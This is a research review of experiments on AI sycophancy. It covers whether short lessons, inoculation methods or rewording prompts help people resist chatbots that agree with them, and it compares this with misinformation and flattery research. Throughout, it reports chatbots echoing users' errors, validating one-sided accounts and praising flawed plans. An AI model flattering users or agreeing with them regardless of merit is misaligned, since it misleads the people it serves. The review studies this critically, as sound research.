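Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested the effect of knowledge about AI almost on its own. They gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of high school eight math puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer. Half of the answers were wrong. Beforehand, all the students read a short introduction to ChatGPT. The 19 in the lesson group also read about how it predicts words, what mistakes it makes and how to write prompts. The extra reading took about three and a half minutes.

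Part of the lesson covered sycophancy without using the word. It explained that asking "Is the following text well-written in terms of style?" may nudge ChatGPT toward "yes," and that it is better to ask for an evaluation and suggestions. The students couldn't apply this advice because they couldn't type anything to ChatGPT, so the lesson could only change how they judged answers already on the screen.

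| | Lesson | No lesson | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong answer | 48.7% | 55.9% | −7 (−27 to +13) |
| Rejected a correct answer | 36.8% | 19.1% | +18 (+2 to +33) |

The intervals are calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. The lesson did not significantly reduce how often students accepted wrong answers, but it nearly doubled how often they rejected correct ones. Counting both kinds of mistake, the average student misjudged 3.4 of the eight answers with the lesson and 3.0 without it. The lesson seems to have made students more distrustful without making them better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

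With so few students, that result could easily change in a larger study. Puppart and Aru also excluded five students who had read the lesson in under 30 seconds, but they report no exclusions from the other group. The lesson group may therefore have had a larger share of careful students, who might have rejected more answers even without the lesson. They also cite an earlier experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake, so short lessons don't necessarily do harm.

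*Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, from the German research center TRR 318, describes two experiments with a similar result. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau had participants classify images with the help of AI advice that got worse as the experiment went on. Urging participants to be skeptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

A more elaborate lesson did better. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had people play the part of a language model being trained. In the last stage, players had to pick which of two acceptable answers would earn the higher reward. This kind of training can make chatbots sycophantic. A control group watched a video on the history of AI. The 274 participants then talked to a chatbot that asked them to donate to Save the Children, tried to get money from them for no particular cause, or steered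 them toward a featured hotel.

The odds of the chatbot succeeding were 42% lower with the game (interval 1% to 66%). If it persuaded half of the control group, for example, it would persuade about 37% of the players. But success rates fell for the charity as well as for the attempted swindle. Among people who paid, players gave the charity more than the control group did ($72 against $63) and gave the swindler less ($43 against $61). This hints that players could tell the two apart, but the comparison leaves out everyone who paid nothing.

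None of these experiments involved a chatbot that agreed with the user. Like the political warnings that Orchinik and Rand tested, the game helped people resist a chatbot that was pushing them to do or believe something. The game may not help someone whose chatbot tells her she was right.

### Teaching people to ask differently

Koyuturk et al. tested a lesson against sycophancy with 60 adults who had little experience of chatbots. Participants read about a survival scenario, ranked items by usefulness, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o, and then gave a final ranking. They did this for two scenarios before the lesson and two after. The researchers scored the rankings against expert rankings, which GPT-4o was not given.

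Everyone first watched a video on sycophancy. One group then got five general tips on writing clear, well-structured prompts. The other got the training on agreement and bias, with tips such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt, asking for criticism and requesting evidence. Because both groups had seen the video, the comparison measures what the extra training added.

GPT-4o tended to repeat people's mistakes. Users' initial rankings contained an average of 2.2 items that the experts would have left out, and each additional wrong item was associated with about a quarter of an extra wrong item in the AI's recommendations. The sycophancy training did not detectably change the share of users' wrong items that the AI repeated, but compared with the general training, it cut by 74% the odds that a wrong item appeared at the same rank the user had given it (interval 27% to 91%).

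Suppose someone wrongly ranks a compass second. After the sycophancy training, GPT-4o was less likely to rank it second too, but about as likely to include it somewhere. This is a small gain, and people's final rankings were no more accurate after the sycophancy training than after the general training. Even this gain is uncertain. On a related measure, GPT-4o had followed the sycophancy group's rankings more closely at the start, so part of the later drop could be a return to normal.

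The study was too small to rule out a modest improvement in accuracy. Koyuturk et al. also didn't examine which tips people used, leaving that for later work, so we can't tell whether the tips failed or people ignored them.

They offer one explanation that bears on which tips are worth teaching. A language model tends to reuse whatever is already in the conversation, so if a user mentions a compass, the model may mention it too simply because the word is there. Asking for criticism would not remove the word, but a user who got the AI's ranking before revealing her own would avoid the problem.

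Longer training can change what people type, at least for a few days. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues ran a two-hour workshop at a French middle school (*Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, 2026). Pupils practiced predicting whether a prompt would get a useful answer, checking the answer and revising the prompt. Two days later, they solved science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out important information.

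Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of these poor prompts, compared with 66.7% for those who hadn't. When they did accept one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, against 28%. Their final answers scored 11.4 out of 20 on average, against 10.3. However, the school assigned whole classes to the workshop by timetable, and 27 pupils who had attended it missed the test, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Clerc and colleagues also say that the workshop did not cover sycophancy. Their study is evidence that practice can change behavior. The pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI barely changed, and those answers did not predict how well they used the chatbot.

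Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, argues that people need to be fooled by a chatbot before they learn when to trust one. He compared his approach to biological inoculation from the start, and later recognized that it matched inoculation theory in psychology. His online programming course had 57 students and an AI co-instructor that spoke aloud in class. He expects learners to start enthusiastic, become disillusioned when the AI fails them, and end up trusting it for some tasks and checking it on others.

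One student asked an AI for feedback on a project's statistical method. The AI praised the method at length, but a classmate immediately spotted a fundamental error. After that, the student always asked "what's wrong with this approach?" before asking for approval.

This shows that the course can be taught and that at least one student changed how they asked. Without a control group, we can't tell whether the course caused the change, and the student might have picked up the same habit from any project that went wrong. We also can't tell from two anecdotes how many of the 57 changed, or whether their judgment improved. Komissarov acknowledges much of this, and adds that he used no validated measures, that the students were probably unusually motivated, and that he may have noticed the cases that fitted his theory. He proposes a randomized trial comparing this kind of course with ordinary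 instruction and with no instruction.

The student's new question can also mislead, because a chatbot that goes along with whatever the user seems to want may find something wrong with a good method. The student would be safer asking what the strongest objection is and whether it is serious enough to matter.

### How the wording changes the answer

The best evidence that wording matters comes from experiments on chatbots alone. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, began with 40 yes-or-no questions on which reasonable people disagree. The researchers turned each question into ten statements, varying how certain the user sounded, whether the belief was attributed to "I" or "the user," and whether the statement was positive or negative. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all of them, and two AI graders scored the answers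 for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

Answers to statements were noticeably more sycophantic than answers to questions, which showed almost no sycophancy. The reported gap was 24 percentage points of the scale, or 3.6 points out of 15. That is surprisingly large given that the median score across all conditions was 1, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

Sycophancy also rose from plain statements to "I believe" and again to "I am convinced," and it was higher for "I believe" than for "the user believes." Dubois and colleagues describe the rise across the first three phrasings as an effect of certainty. But nearly all of it came between the plain statement and "I believe," and "I believe couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds" doesn't sound more certain than the same claim without "I believe," though it does show the chatbot that somebody holds the view.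 The step from "I believe" to "I am convinced" tests certainty more cleanly, and it was only about an eighth as large as the first step.

They then tried to reduce sycophancy by having a model rewrite statements as questions before answering. Here is one of their examples:

- **Statement:** "I believe couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds."
- **Question:** "Do couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds?"

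They compared this with telling the model not to be sycophantic. The table shows how much each method lowered the odds of a higher sycophancy score, calculated from their statistical model's coefficients.

| Treatment of the user's statement | Reduction in odds |
|---|---|
| Model told not to be sycophantic | 46% |
| Model rewrites the statement as a question, then answers it | 62% |
| A second model rewrites it, and the first sees only the question | 81% |

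The last method probably worked best because the answering model never received the user's opinion. When one model did both jobs, it still had the original statement in its context.

Other experiments suggest that leaving out an opinion matters more than phrasing the message as a question. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about everyday decisions, such as what to name a cat, and allowed only "yes" or "no" as an answer. Adding "I've settled on Luna" before "Is it the better choice?" raised agreement by 24 points on average, with increases in 105 of the models.

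Models agreed more when the user sounded unsure. They said "yes" to "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" 68% of the time, compared with 48% for the neutral question and 41% for "Luna is the better choice, right?" Many recent models agreed less when the user added "right?" For example, the agreement rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was 32 points lower with "right?" than with the neutral question, but 14 points higher with "maybe?" Some of the extra agreement with "maybe?" may be reasonable, since the user could be asking only whether Luna might be better.

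Answers to neutral questions also varied with the wording. Models said yes to "Should I go with Luna?" 71% of the time, but only 31% of the time when the user named both options and asked whether Luna was the better one. Parikh tested every pair of options again with the names swapped, so a model that said yes 71% of the time must often have approved of both names. A user who asks "Should I take the job?" may learn more by naming the alternative.

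Hedging did help on questions with a definite answer. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) gave 14 models about 42,000 factual questions, with and without a user's suggested answer. A wrong suggestion made every model less accurate, but accuracy fell least when the user was "not very sure." The most harmful wording was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", which cut average accuracy from 57% to 28%. Whether a tentative tone generally helps is unclear, so leaving the opinion out is safer than softening it.

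Leaving out a suggested answer can make the model's answer less accurate, because a correct suggestion made all 14 models more accurate. A user who just wants the right answer, and has good reason to think she knows it, might do better to mention it. But if she wants to check her own answer, a response that depends on her suggestion is weak evidence that she is right.

Another approach leaves the user's opinion in the prompt but makes the model consider the opposite one. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) had six models work out what they would have answered if the user had assumed the reverse. This brought sycophancy close to zero, and the models still responded to genuine evidence. Telling the models not to be sycophantic helped only moderately and sometimes backfired.

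Personal conflicts are harder to put neutrally. In one example from *SyPS* (2026), someone wanted to be paid for emotional labor. A model judged this person to be in the wrong when asked neutrally, but not when the wording sought validation. Ruth could avoid such wording by asking "Was it wrong to leave the wedding?", but her account of the quarrel would still be her own. The models in *ELEPHANT* often cleared both parties to the same dispute when asked only for a verdict. Rewording the question is therefore not enough, and Ruth would also have to describe the evening as her brother would.

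### Whether people would keep it up

People tend to prefer agreeable chatbots, so they may not keep up a habit that gets them less agreement. Someone looking for comfort has less reason to want an independent answer than someone checking a tax calculation. The habit is also hardest to follow when it matters most. On the night of the wedding, Ruth is more likely to type "I can't believe what he did to me" than a balanced question. The workshop run by Clerc and colleagues changed behavior two days later, but it was tested in a classroom, on science problems where pupils had no opinion to defend.

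If the rewriting step were a default setting, it would not depend on users' willpower. The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell*, a short summary of its experiments, suggests that developers add the step to the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot. Users could then type as usual. Having one model both rewrite and answer takes only a few lines of instructions, but the more effective version needs a second model.

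This reply addresses the concern about effort, but automatic rewriting creates other problems. Dubois and colleagues warn that it could subtly change what users mean, especially on medical and mental health topics, and could remove empathy where people need it. If someone writes "I believe my marriage is over," a chatbot that answers "Is the marriage over?" may give a balanced analysis to a person who wanted to talk about a loss. A company that trains its chatbot on users' approval would also have a reason to turn the rewriting off.

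It is also unclear how well rewriting would work in a long conversation, because the experiments used single messages. By the tenth message, the user has usually made her opinion plain, and rewriting only the latest message leaves her earlier ones in the conversation, along with the chatbot's agreement. In the chat logs that Mehta and colleagues studied, a chatbot's past messages strongly influenced its later ones. Starting a new conversation with a neutral question would avoid this problem, but it again depends on the user forming a habit.

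These wording experiments all measured what models wrote, and none measured what users believed afterwards, which is the larger gap in the evidence. Getting better answers doesn't guarantee that users will make better judgments. In Naveed and Fain's study, participants changed their opinions about as often with a chatbot told to put accuracy first as with the others. But when Batista and Griffiths replaced a chatbot's confirming examples with random ones, five times as many people solved the puzzle. Rewriting is most likely to help when it brings in information the user didn't have, and less likely to help when it only makes the tone cooler.

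No published trial appears to have taught people to turn statements into questions and then measured their beliefs. A useful trial would have three groups discuss a real conflict with an ordinary chatbot. One group would first learn the habit, one would learn nothing, and one would use software that automatically rewrites their messages as questions. If only the software changed how people judged themselves, the habit would be effective but people would not be following it. If neither the lesson nor the software did, less sycophantic answers would not be enough to change those judgments.

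## Inoculation against misinformation and how fast it wears off

A lesson about sycophancy does little good if people forget it within a week. Psychologists have measured how quickly the protection from such lessons fades, mostly for lessons against misinformation. Many of those draw on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the early 1960s.

### McGuire's theory and its modern form

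McGuire began with beliefs that almost nobody questions, such as the value of brushing one's teeth. He suspected these beliefs are easy to overturn because people have never had to defend them. His remedy starts with a warning that others may attack the belief, which creates a sense of threat. People then encounter a weakened attack and its refutation, such as a claim that brushing wears away enamel, followed by an explanation of how a soft brush avoids this. Finally, they practice counterarguing, either by writing counterarguments themselves (active treatments) or by reading ones supplied to them (passive treatments).

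According to *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19*, presenting an argument together with its refutation makes the argument too weak to change people's minds but still strong enough to get them thinking critically.

In a 2010 meta-analysis summarized in *Inoculation works and health advocacy backfires*, John Banas and Stephen Rains found that inoculated people resisted later attacks on their views better, on average, than people who received no message or one that only supported their views. Inoculation worked about as well against arguments it had not covered as against those it had.

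Modern lessons against misinformation make use of that breadth. Some still refute a particular claim, but many teach the techniques that misleading messages share, because the same techniques recur as the claims change from day to day. In the online game *Bad News*, which more than a million people have played, players win followers by spreading fake news and learn six techniques as they do so, including impersonation, trolling and conspiracy theories.

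Videos are a quicker way to inoculate people. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) tested five 90-second videos, each about one manipulation technique, such as scapegoating or presenting a false choice between two options. Each video warned viewers, explained the technique and showed a harmless, humorous example. Participants then rated social media posts, some manipulative and some neutral.

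In the first five experiments, with 5,416 Americans, the videos improved recognition of the technique by a Cohen's d of 0.28 to 0.68. The effect on how well people told trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones was about a third to a half as large (0.10 to 0.32), and the effect on which posts they would share was mostly smaller still (0.10 to 0.22). The sycophancy warnings also changed what people noticed more than what they did next.

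The effect was also much smaller outside the laboratory. Roozenbeek and colleagues ran two of the videos as YouTube advertisements and, within 24 hours, asked some viewers to name the technique used in a single headline. They collected 22,632 answers, including some from a comparison group that had not seen the videos. The estimated improvement was just below the smallest they had considered worthwhile. The share of correct answers rose by at most about 4.5 percentage points.

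### How much is left after a month

Most studies of inoculation against misinformation do not show how long the protection lasts. Of the 42 studies pooled in *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, 35 measured the effect immediately after the inoculation. The fullest evidence on decay comes from *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025), which reports five experiments with 11,759 people and covers inoculation by text, game and video.

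The lesson was about a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about whether humans are warming the climate. Participants saw the petition immediately, 8 days or 29 days after the lesson, then estimated what percentage of climate scientists accept human-caused warming. Among people who had no lesson, the petition lowered the average estimate from 84% to 80%. Among those who had just read the lesson, the average rose from 85% to 92%. The lesson also gave the correct figure, 97%, which probably explains part of its effect.

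In the game experiment, people played *Bad News* and rated how reliable misleading posts were. In the video experiments, they watched a lesson on emotional language and judged which posts were manipulative. Some participants in each format received a booster about nine days after the lesson. The text group read the same message again, and the game group played a five-minute version with a new scenario.

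In an earlier paper, *Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2020) followed players of *Bad News* for longer and compared them with people who had played Tetris. The table shows how much of each lesson's initial effect remained, calculated from the published effect sizes and average ratings.

| Lesson | People | First effect | Share left without a booster | Share left with a booster |
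|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate text (2025) | 1,825 | d = 0.74 | 52% after 8 days, 38% after 29 days | 64% after 29 days |
| *Bad News* (2025) | 674 | d = 0.78 | 31% after 9 days (not significant), no significant effect after 29 days | No significant effect after 29 days |
| Video on emotional language (2025) | 2,220 | d = 0.30 | 78% after 29 days | 85% to 149% after 29 days, depending on the booster |
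| *Bad News* (2020), four tests after the game | 118 | 0.53 points on a 7-point scale | 108% after 1 week, 123% after 5 weeks, 100% after 13 weeks | No booster |
| *Bad News* (2020), two tests after the game | 110 | 0.43 points on a 7-point scale | 35% after 9 weeks | No booster |

The effect of the text fell by about half in the first 8 days and by much less over the next three weeks. These experiments found no sign that protection grew for a few days while people thought up counterarguments, as some earlier theorists had expected it to.

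These shares of the remaining effect are rough estimates. The confidence interval for the text's effect after 29 days runs from 0.09 to 0.47, so anywhere from about an eighth to almost two-thirds of the initial effect could have remained. In the text and game experiments, nearly half of the participants due for a test after a month dropped out.

The data from Maertens and colleagues barely support their suggestion that the effects of games wear off faster than those of text. After eight or nine days, the effects were 0.38 for the text and 0.24 for the game, with widely overlapping intervals. The game experiment had about a third as many people as the text experiment, so its effect would have lost statistical significance sooner even if both had faded at the same rate.

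A trial of another game, *Bad Vaxx*, about vaccine misinformation, provides weaker evidence than its reported effects suggest. Maertens, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2022), in *Reports on Task WP2.2 (inoculation and diffusion)*, tested each participant once, on a random day up to a month after the game. They report a d of 0.76 over the first ten days and no significant effect after that. People who played the game a second time had a d of 1.13 (interval 0.34 to 1.93) after three to four weeks, which would mean the booster more than restored the effect. The final sample was 3,805, but the reported degrees of freedom, which depend on how many people an analysis includes, imply only about 46 people in the first comparison and 125 in the last, spread over five groups.

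Players of *Bad Vaxx* also wrote messages passing on what they had learned, but reading one did not significantly protect people who hadn't played (d = 0.13).

The effects of digital media literacy lessons also fade. *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family* lists similar drops, from 0.20 to 0.08 in the United States and from 0.13 to 0.05 in India.

### Forgetting, and the effect of taking a test

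The best way to restore a lesson's effect depends on why it faded. If people have stopped worrying about misinformation, a reminder of the danger should help, but if they have forgotten what the lesson taught, they need to learn it again. Maertens and colleagues measured memory with a quiz on the lesson, and motivation with ratings of how motivated people felt to resist misinformation. Memory predicted resistance better than motivation did. In the game experiment, motivation was related to resistance only because motivated people remembered more.

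One of the video experiments compared three boosters. The first repeated the original video, the second reviewed how to spot emotional language without stressing the danger, and the third stressed the danger without reviewing the technique. After 29 days, the effect was 0.23 without a booster, 0.25 with the repeated video, 0.44 with the review and 0.26 with the danger video. By a rough calculation from the published figures, only the review clearly did better than no booster.

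These results favor forgetting as the explanation, but some details don't fit. People who saw the video again remembered at least as much of the lesson as those who saw the review, yet they judged posts hardly any better than people with no booster. The short version of *Bad News* also improved memory without a detectable effect on how people rated misleading posts a month later. The danger video didn't raise motivation, so the experiment couldn't test whether stronger motivation would have helped.

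Taking a test can work as a booster too, because it makes people recall the lesson and use it. Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test*, showed people an inoculation video and tested some of them straight afterwards by having them evaluate social media posts. Two days later, the people who had taken this immediate test were still better than a control group at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones (d = 0.42), while those who had only watched the video were no better than the control group (d = 0.01). A second experiment, which used a game instead of a video, had a very similar result.

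This probably explains much of the variation in the table. When players of *Bad News* took four tests, the whole effect remained after 13 weeks, but when they took two, about a third remained after 9 weeks. Those experiments were small and had different participants, so the comparison is only suggestive. People in the video experiment had also taken a test right after watching, so an ordinary viewer would probably keep much less of the effect than the 78% that remained after a month.

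The American Psychological Association's *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* reports that protection can last three months or more when people get "brief reminders of the inoculation." In the 13-week experiment, however, the players only rated headlines again, without any reminder of the lesson's content. A school could easily add a test like this to a lesson, but most people who see a banner or an advertisement never take one.

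### Better judgment or more suspicion

Researchers also disagree about what these lessons teach. In the 13-week experiment, *Bad News* lowered players' ratings of fake headlines by 0.61 points, but it also lowered their ratings of true headlines by 0.41. People who played Tetris barely changed their ratings of true headlines. Maertens and colleagues left the true headlines out of their main analysis and considered the average rating for those headlines unreliable, because there were only three.

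*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalyzed five earlier studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, a similar game about COVID-19, using ratings of both true and fake headlines. It measured discrimination as the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true headline as more reliable than a randomly chosen fake one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives a score of 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Someone who starts rating every headline one point lower keeps the same score, because the order of the headlines hasn't changed.

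When the true and fake headlines were comparable, the games made players more suspicious of all news without improving their ability to tell true from fake (discrimination). For example, *Good News about Bad News* had reported that *Bad News* affected reliability ratings with an effect size of d = 0.60. In the reanalysis, players' general suspicion rose by 0.47, while their discrimination improved by only 0.09, which was not significant. Among 1,771 players of *Go Viral!*, the average discrimination score went from 0.89 to 0.90.

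The reanalysis also has weaknesses. It is hard to measure how well a person tells true headlines from false ones using only three true headlines, so failing to detect an improvement in a small experiment is weak evidence that there was none. People who already score 0.89 also have limited room to improve.

Supporters of inoculation replied with a larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) covered 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that both games and videos helped people tell reliable information from misinformation without making them more suspicious overall. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal of the earlier reanalysis. Stephan Lewandowsky and Sander van der Linden, who helped develop these lessons, co-wrote the meta-analysis. The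 critics also have an interest in the outcome, since they are developing a rival form of training that uses examples instead of rules.

The critics still disagree. Two months later, Seabrooke and colleagues reported that the game *Bad News* had not improved the ability of 150 Indian adults to tell true headlines from false ones (d = 0.04), although an earlier study of 1,002 people in India had found a gain of 0.45. The earlier study showed everyone the same set of headlines before the game and a different set afterward, so the second set may have been easier to sort. Seabrooke and colleagues varied the order, but their sample was too small to detect a gain much below 0.3.

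In their own summary of past experiments, nearly all the estimates show discrimination improving after the game, but most of the gains are below 0.2. This may reconcile the two sides, because pooling many experiments could reveal a real but small improvement that single experiments miss. Seabrooke and colleagues regard the smallest of these gains as negligible.

The evidence is stronger for videos than for *Bad News*. In the video experiments, people saw either a manipulative or a neutral version of the same story, and about half of the posts were neutral. General suspicion would therefore have raised the ratings of both kinds of post.

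One reason the game might teach suspicion, according to Seabrooke and colleagues, is that it trains people to spot false news but hardly covers how to recognize true news. In experiments they cite, having players also judge headlines and receive feedback helped only slightly.

### What might carry over to agreeable chatbots

Making people suspicious of everything would do more harm with chatbots than with fake headlines, because a chatbot that agrees with its user is often right. It is also harder to teach people which agreement to reject than to teach them to spot emotional language. Emotional language is visible in the text, and an editor can remove it by changing a few words, but "you were right to leave" reads the same whether or not a user was right to walk out of her brother's wedding.

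A lesson could still teach people to look for what a reply leaves out. Ruth could learn to ask whether the chatbot has said anything on her brother's behalf. But this habit would fail against a chatbot that briefly mentions her brother's feelings and then dismisses them.

McGuire's method protects a belief from attack, but an agreeable chatbot attacks only Ruth's doubts about her belief, so a lesson would have to protect those doubts. Komissarov, who favors inoculation against AI's influence, accepts that the theory fits only loosely, since the aim is to build a new skill instead of defending an existing attitude. He also suspects that lessons as short as the misinformation videos may not be enough, and says that the theory is untested in this area.

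Inoculation may work even though people welcome agreement. Traberg, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2024) found that people were more easily misled by news outlets on their own political side, but playing *Bad News* made them less susceptible to misinformation from outlets on either side. However, the headlines in the study were not political, and none was about the reader. Ruth has more to lose by doubting a chatbot that calls her behavior reasonable than by doubting a newspaper she likes.

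Motivation may therefore matter more for resisting sycophancy than it did in the experiments by Maertens and colleagues. Their participants already wanted to resist misinformation, rating their motivation at about 5 out of 7 on average, so differences in memory could more easily affect the results. People who enjoy a chatbot's approval might remember a lesson well but not want to apply it.

Besides warning people, a lesson closer to McGuire's design could show a chatbot praising a stranger's absurd plan, such as quitting a job to sell homemade parachutes, and then explain what the chatbot left out. Learners could then write the reply an honest friend would have given. Roozenbeek and colleagues chose humorous, fictional examples partly to avoid making viewers defensive, and the same approach would let people practice before their own conduct is being judged.

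### Daily use as practice or as counter-training

Lessons about misinformation may fade partly because people seldom use them. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day has far more chances to use a lesson about sycophancy, and if being tested on a lesson can help people remember it, regular use might too.

Tests prompt people to use what they have learned. In the misinformation experiments, a researcher asked participants how manipulative or reliable a post was. A chatbot doesn't normally ask whether its last answer was too flattering, so a user can have a hundred conversations without recalling the lesson. A company could occasionally ask users what the strongest objection to an answer would be. If the testing effect carries over, this might protect people better than a permanent banner they no longer read.

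Daily use could also undo the lesson. Suppose one in ten of a chatbot's agreements is unwarranted, and a user carefully checks five of them. There is a 59% chance that all five are warranted. The user may reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time and stop before encountering an unwarranted one. In a personal conflict, the user may never find out whether the chatbot was wrong. If a chatbot tells Ruth she doesn't need to call her brother and she never does, she gets no feedback on that advice.

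Nobody appears to have published a trial that taught or warned people about sycophancy and then tested them again days or weeks later. The closest is the French school workshop by Clerc and colleagues, which included a test two days later but did not cover sycophancy. In a three-week study, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues followed people who used an agreeable chatbot, but did not test whether a lesson could reduce its influence.

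Testing whether a sycophancy lesson still works after a month would require thousands of people. Suppose the lesson initially changed people's judgments of their own conduct by a d of 0.2, and 38% of that effect remained after a month, as with the climate text. Reliably detecting the remaining effect of about 0.08 would take about 2,450 people per group. If 48% dropped out before the final test, researchers would have to recruit about 4,700 per group.

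A test after two days would be cheaper, since fewer people would drop out. It could still be informative, because the video's effect had disappeared after two days in the experiment by Capewell and colleagues. The researchers would have to leave some participants untested on the first day. Otherwise, they could mistake a benefit of the first-day test for a lasting effect of the lesson.

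## Flattery and biased advice that people recognize as such

People can remember a lesson about flattery and still enjoy being flattered. Long before chatbots, psychologists and marketing researchers ran experiments on customers, computer users and clients who knew at the time the praise or advice was suspect. The results help explain why a warning might lower someone's opinion of an agreeable chatbot without changing much else.

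### When people use what they know about persuasion

The usual starting point is *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994), a theory of how people develop and use persuasion knowledge. Recognizing a tactic changes what a message means. When a shop assistant says that a jacket suits a customer, she learns something about the jacket if she takes this as an honest opinion, but about the assistant if she takes it as a way of selling jackets.

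To cope with a shop assistant's flattery, a customer has to notice the attempt to persuade her, work out what the assistant wants, and know enough about clothes to judge the jacket for herself. Depending on her goals, she may enjoy the compliment and leave without buying, without having to resist the flattery. She may even trust the assistant more. *Beyond Skepticism* found in four studies that drawing on persuasion knowledge can make a seller more credible.

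People often fail to use this knowledge, however. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, found that whether people use it depends on how readily a selling motive comes to mind and how much attention they have to spare. As Xing explains in *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)*, they compared flattery before a purchase, when the motive is obvious, with flattery after it. They also compared customers, who are busy dealing with the salesperson, with observers. Both groups used their persuasion knowledge when the motive was obvious, but when it was less obvious, customers thought the salesperson more sincere than observers did.

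Xing's notes include two more results that matter for warnings. Prompting busy customers to think about persuasion motives beforehand, in a setting unrelated to sales, could make them more suspicious. General knowledge of persuasion tactics did not have this effect.

Shoppers can also be too suspicious. Main's *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions*, which used written scenarios, found that people adjusted accurately for flattery before a purchase but reacted more negatively than was warranted to flattery afterwards. This overreaction is called the sinister attribution error. Florida State University (2007) describes a field test with 102 participants at a sunglasses kiosk, where clerks gave stock compliments before the sale, gave them after it, or only chatted. Calling this suspicion an error may be harsh, since even after a sale a clerk may want the customer to come back.

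### Whether a chatbot sets off suspicion

Campbell and Kirmani's account implies that an agreeable chatbot should arouse little suspicion, because the company's interest in having users return is about as hard to see as a clerk's motive for flattering a customer after a sale. The user is also occupied with the conversation. Someone describing how she walked out of her brother's wedding has to remember the evening, put it into words and deal with being upset. A friend who read the conversation later, as an observer, would be more likely to notice that the chatbot never questioned her.

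People seem quick to notice when someone else is being flattered. In *Too Naïve to Lead*, Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2024) argue that leaders who reward flatterers risk looking naive to observers. Ruth could use this by showing the conversation to someone else, or by rereading it a few days later as if a stranger had written it.

The finding about motives also suggests a flaw in the banners that Ibrahim and colleagues tested. Those banners warned that chatbots agree with users who are wrong, but didn't explain why a chatbot would do that. The political warning that Orchinik and Rand tested mentioned motives other than informing people, and it reduced persuasion. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to show that mentioning motives made the difference. But a banner could easily include a motive, for example by saying that companies train chatbots partly on users' approval and benefit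 when users come back. An inexpensive experiment could compare that banner with the existing one.

People may recognize heavy flattery from a chatbot even without a warning banner. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with one of four versions of GPT-4o. The chatbot either argued the user's side or kept giving both sides, and it either praised the user or kept a neutral tone. Participants then rated how authentic it seemed, from 1 to 7.

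| | Argued the user's side | Gave both sides |
|---|---|---|
| With praise | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreeing with people made the chatbot seem less authentic when it also praised them, but more authentic when its tone was neutral. Sun and Wang suggest that praise and agreement together pass a threshold at which people start to suspect a motive. They did not measure persuasion knowledge directly, although they did ask participants whether the chatbot was pretending in order to please. The evidence is also weaker than the paper's wording implies. The effect of agreement differed significantly between the praising and neutral chatbots (p = 0.033), but the published standard errors suggest that it would not be significant for either chatbot alone.

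If the pattern is real, persuasion knowledge protects people mainly from clumsy flattery. A chatbot that calmly gives reasons for the user's opinion would go unnoticed, or even gain trust. Participants barely noticed the agreement. They rated how far the chatbot had adapted to their views at an average of 4.58 out of 7 for the versions that argued only their side and 4.01 for the balanced ones.

### Praise from a computer that could not judge

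In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) tested how people respond to praise they know is meaningless. Their 41 participants played a guessing game, which Miura and Nittono describe in detail in *Effects of a computer's messages on the user's feeling and action selection*. The player thought of an animal, and the computer tried to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. If the computer guessed wrong, the player wrote a new question to help it do better. One group received praise that supposedly reflected the quality of their questions. A second group received praise after learning that it had no connection to their work, and a third received only generic feedback.

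The players who knew the praise was empty still felt better than those who got generic feedback. They also enjoyed the interaction more, liked the computer more and thought they had performed better. Their responses were similar to those of players who believed the praise was sincere.

This experiment is an unusually close parallel to sycophancy because people rated both their own performance and the computer. But with about 14 people in each group, it could reliably detect only very large differences (a Cohen's d of around 1.1), so it is weak evidence that empty praise works as well as sincere praise.

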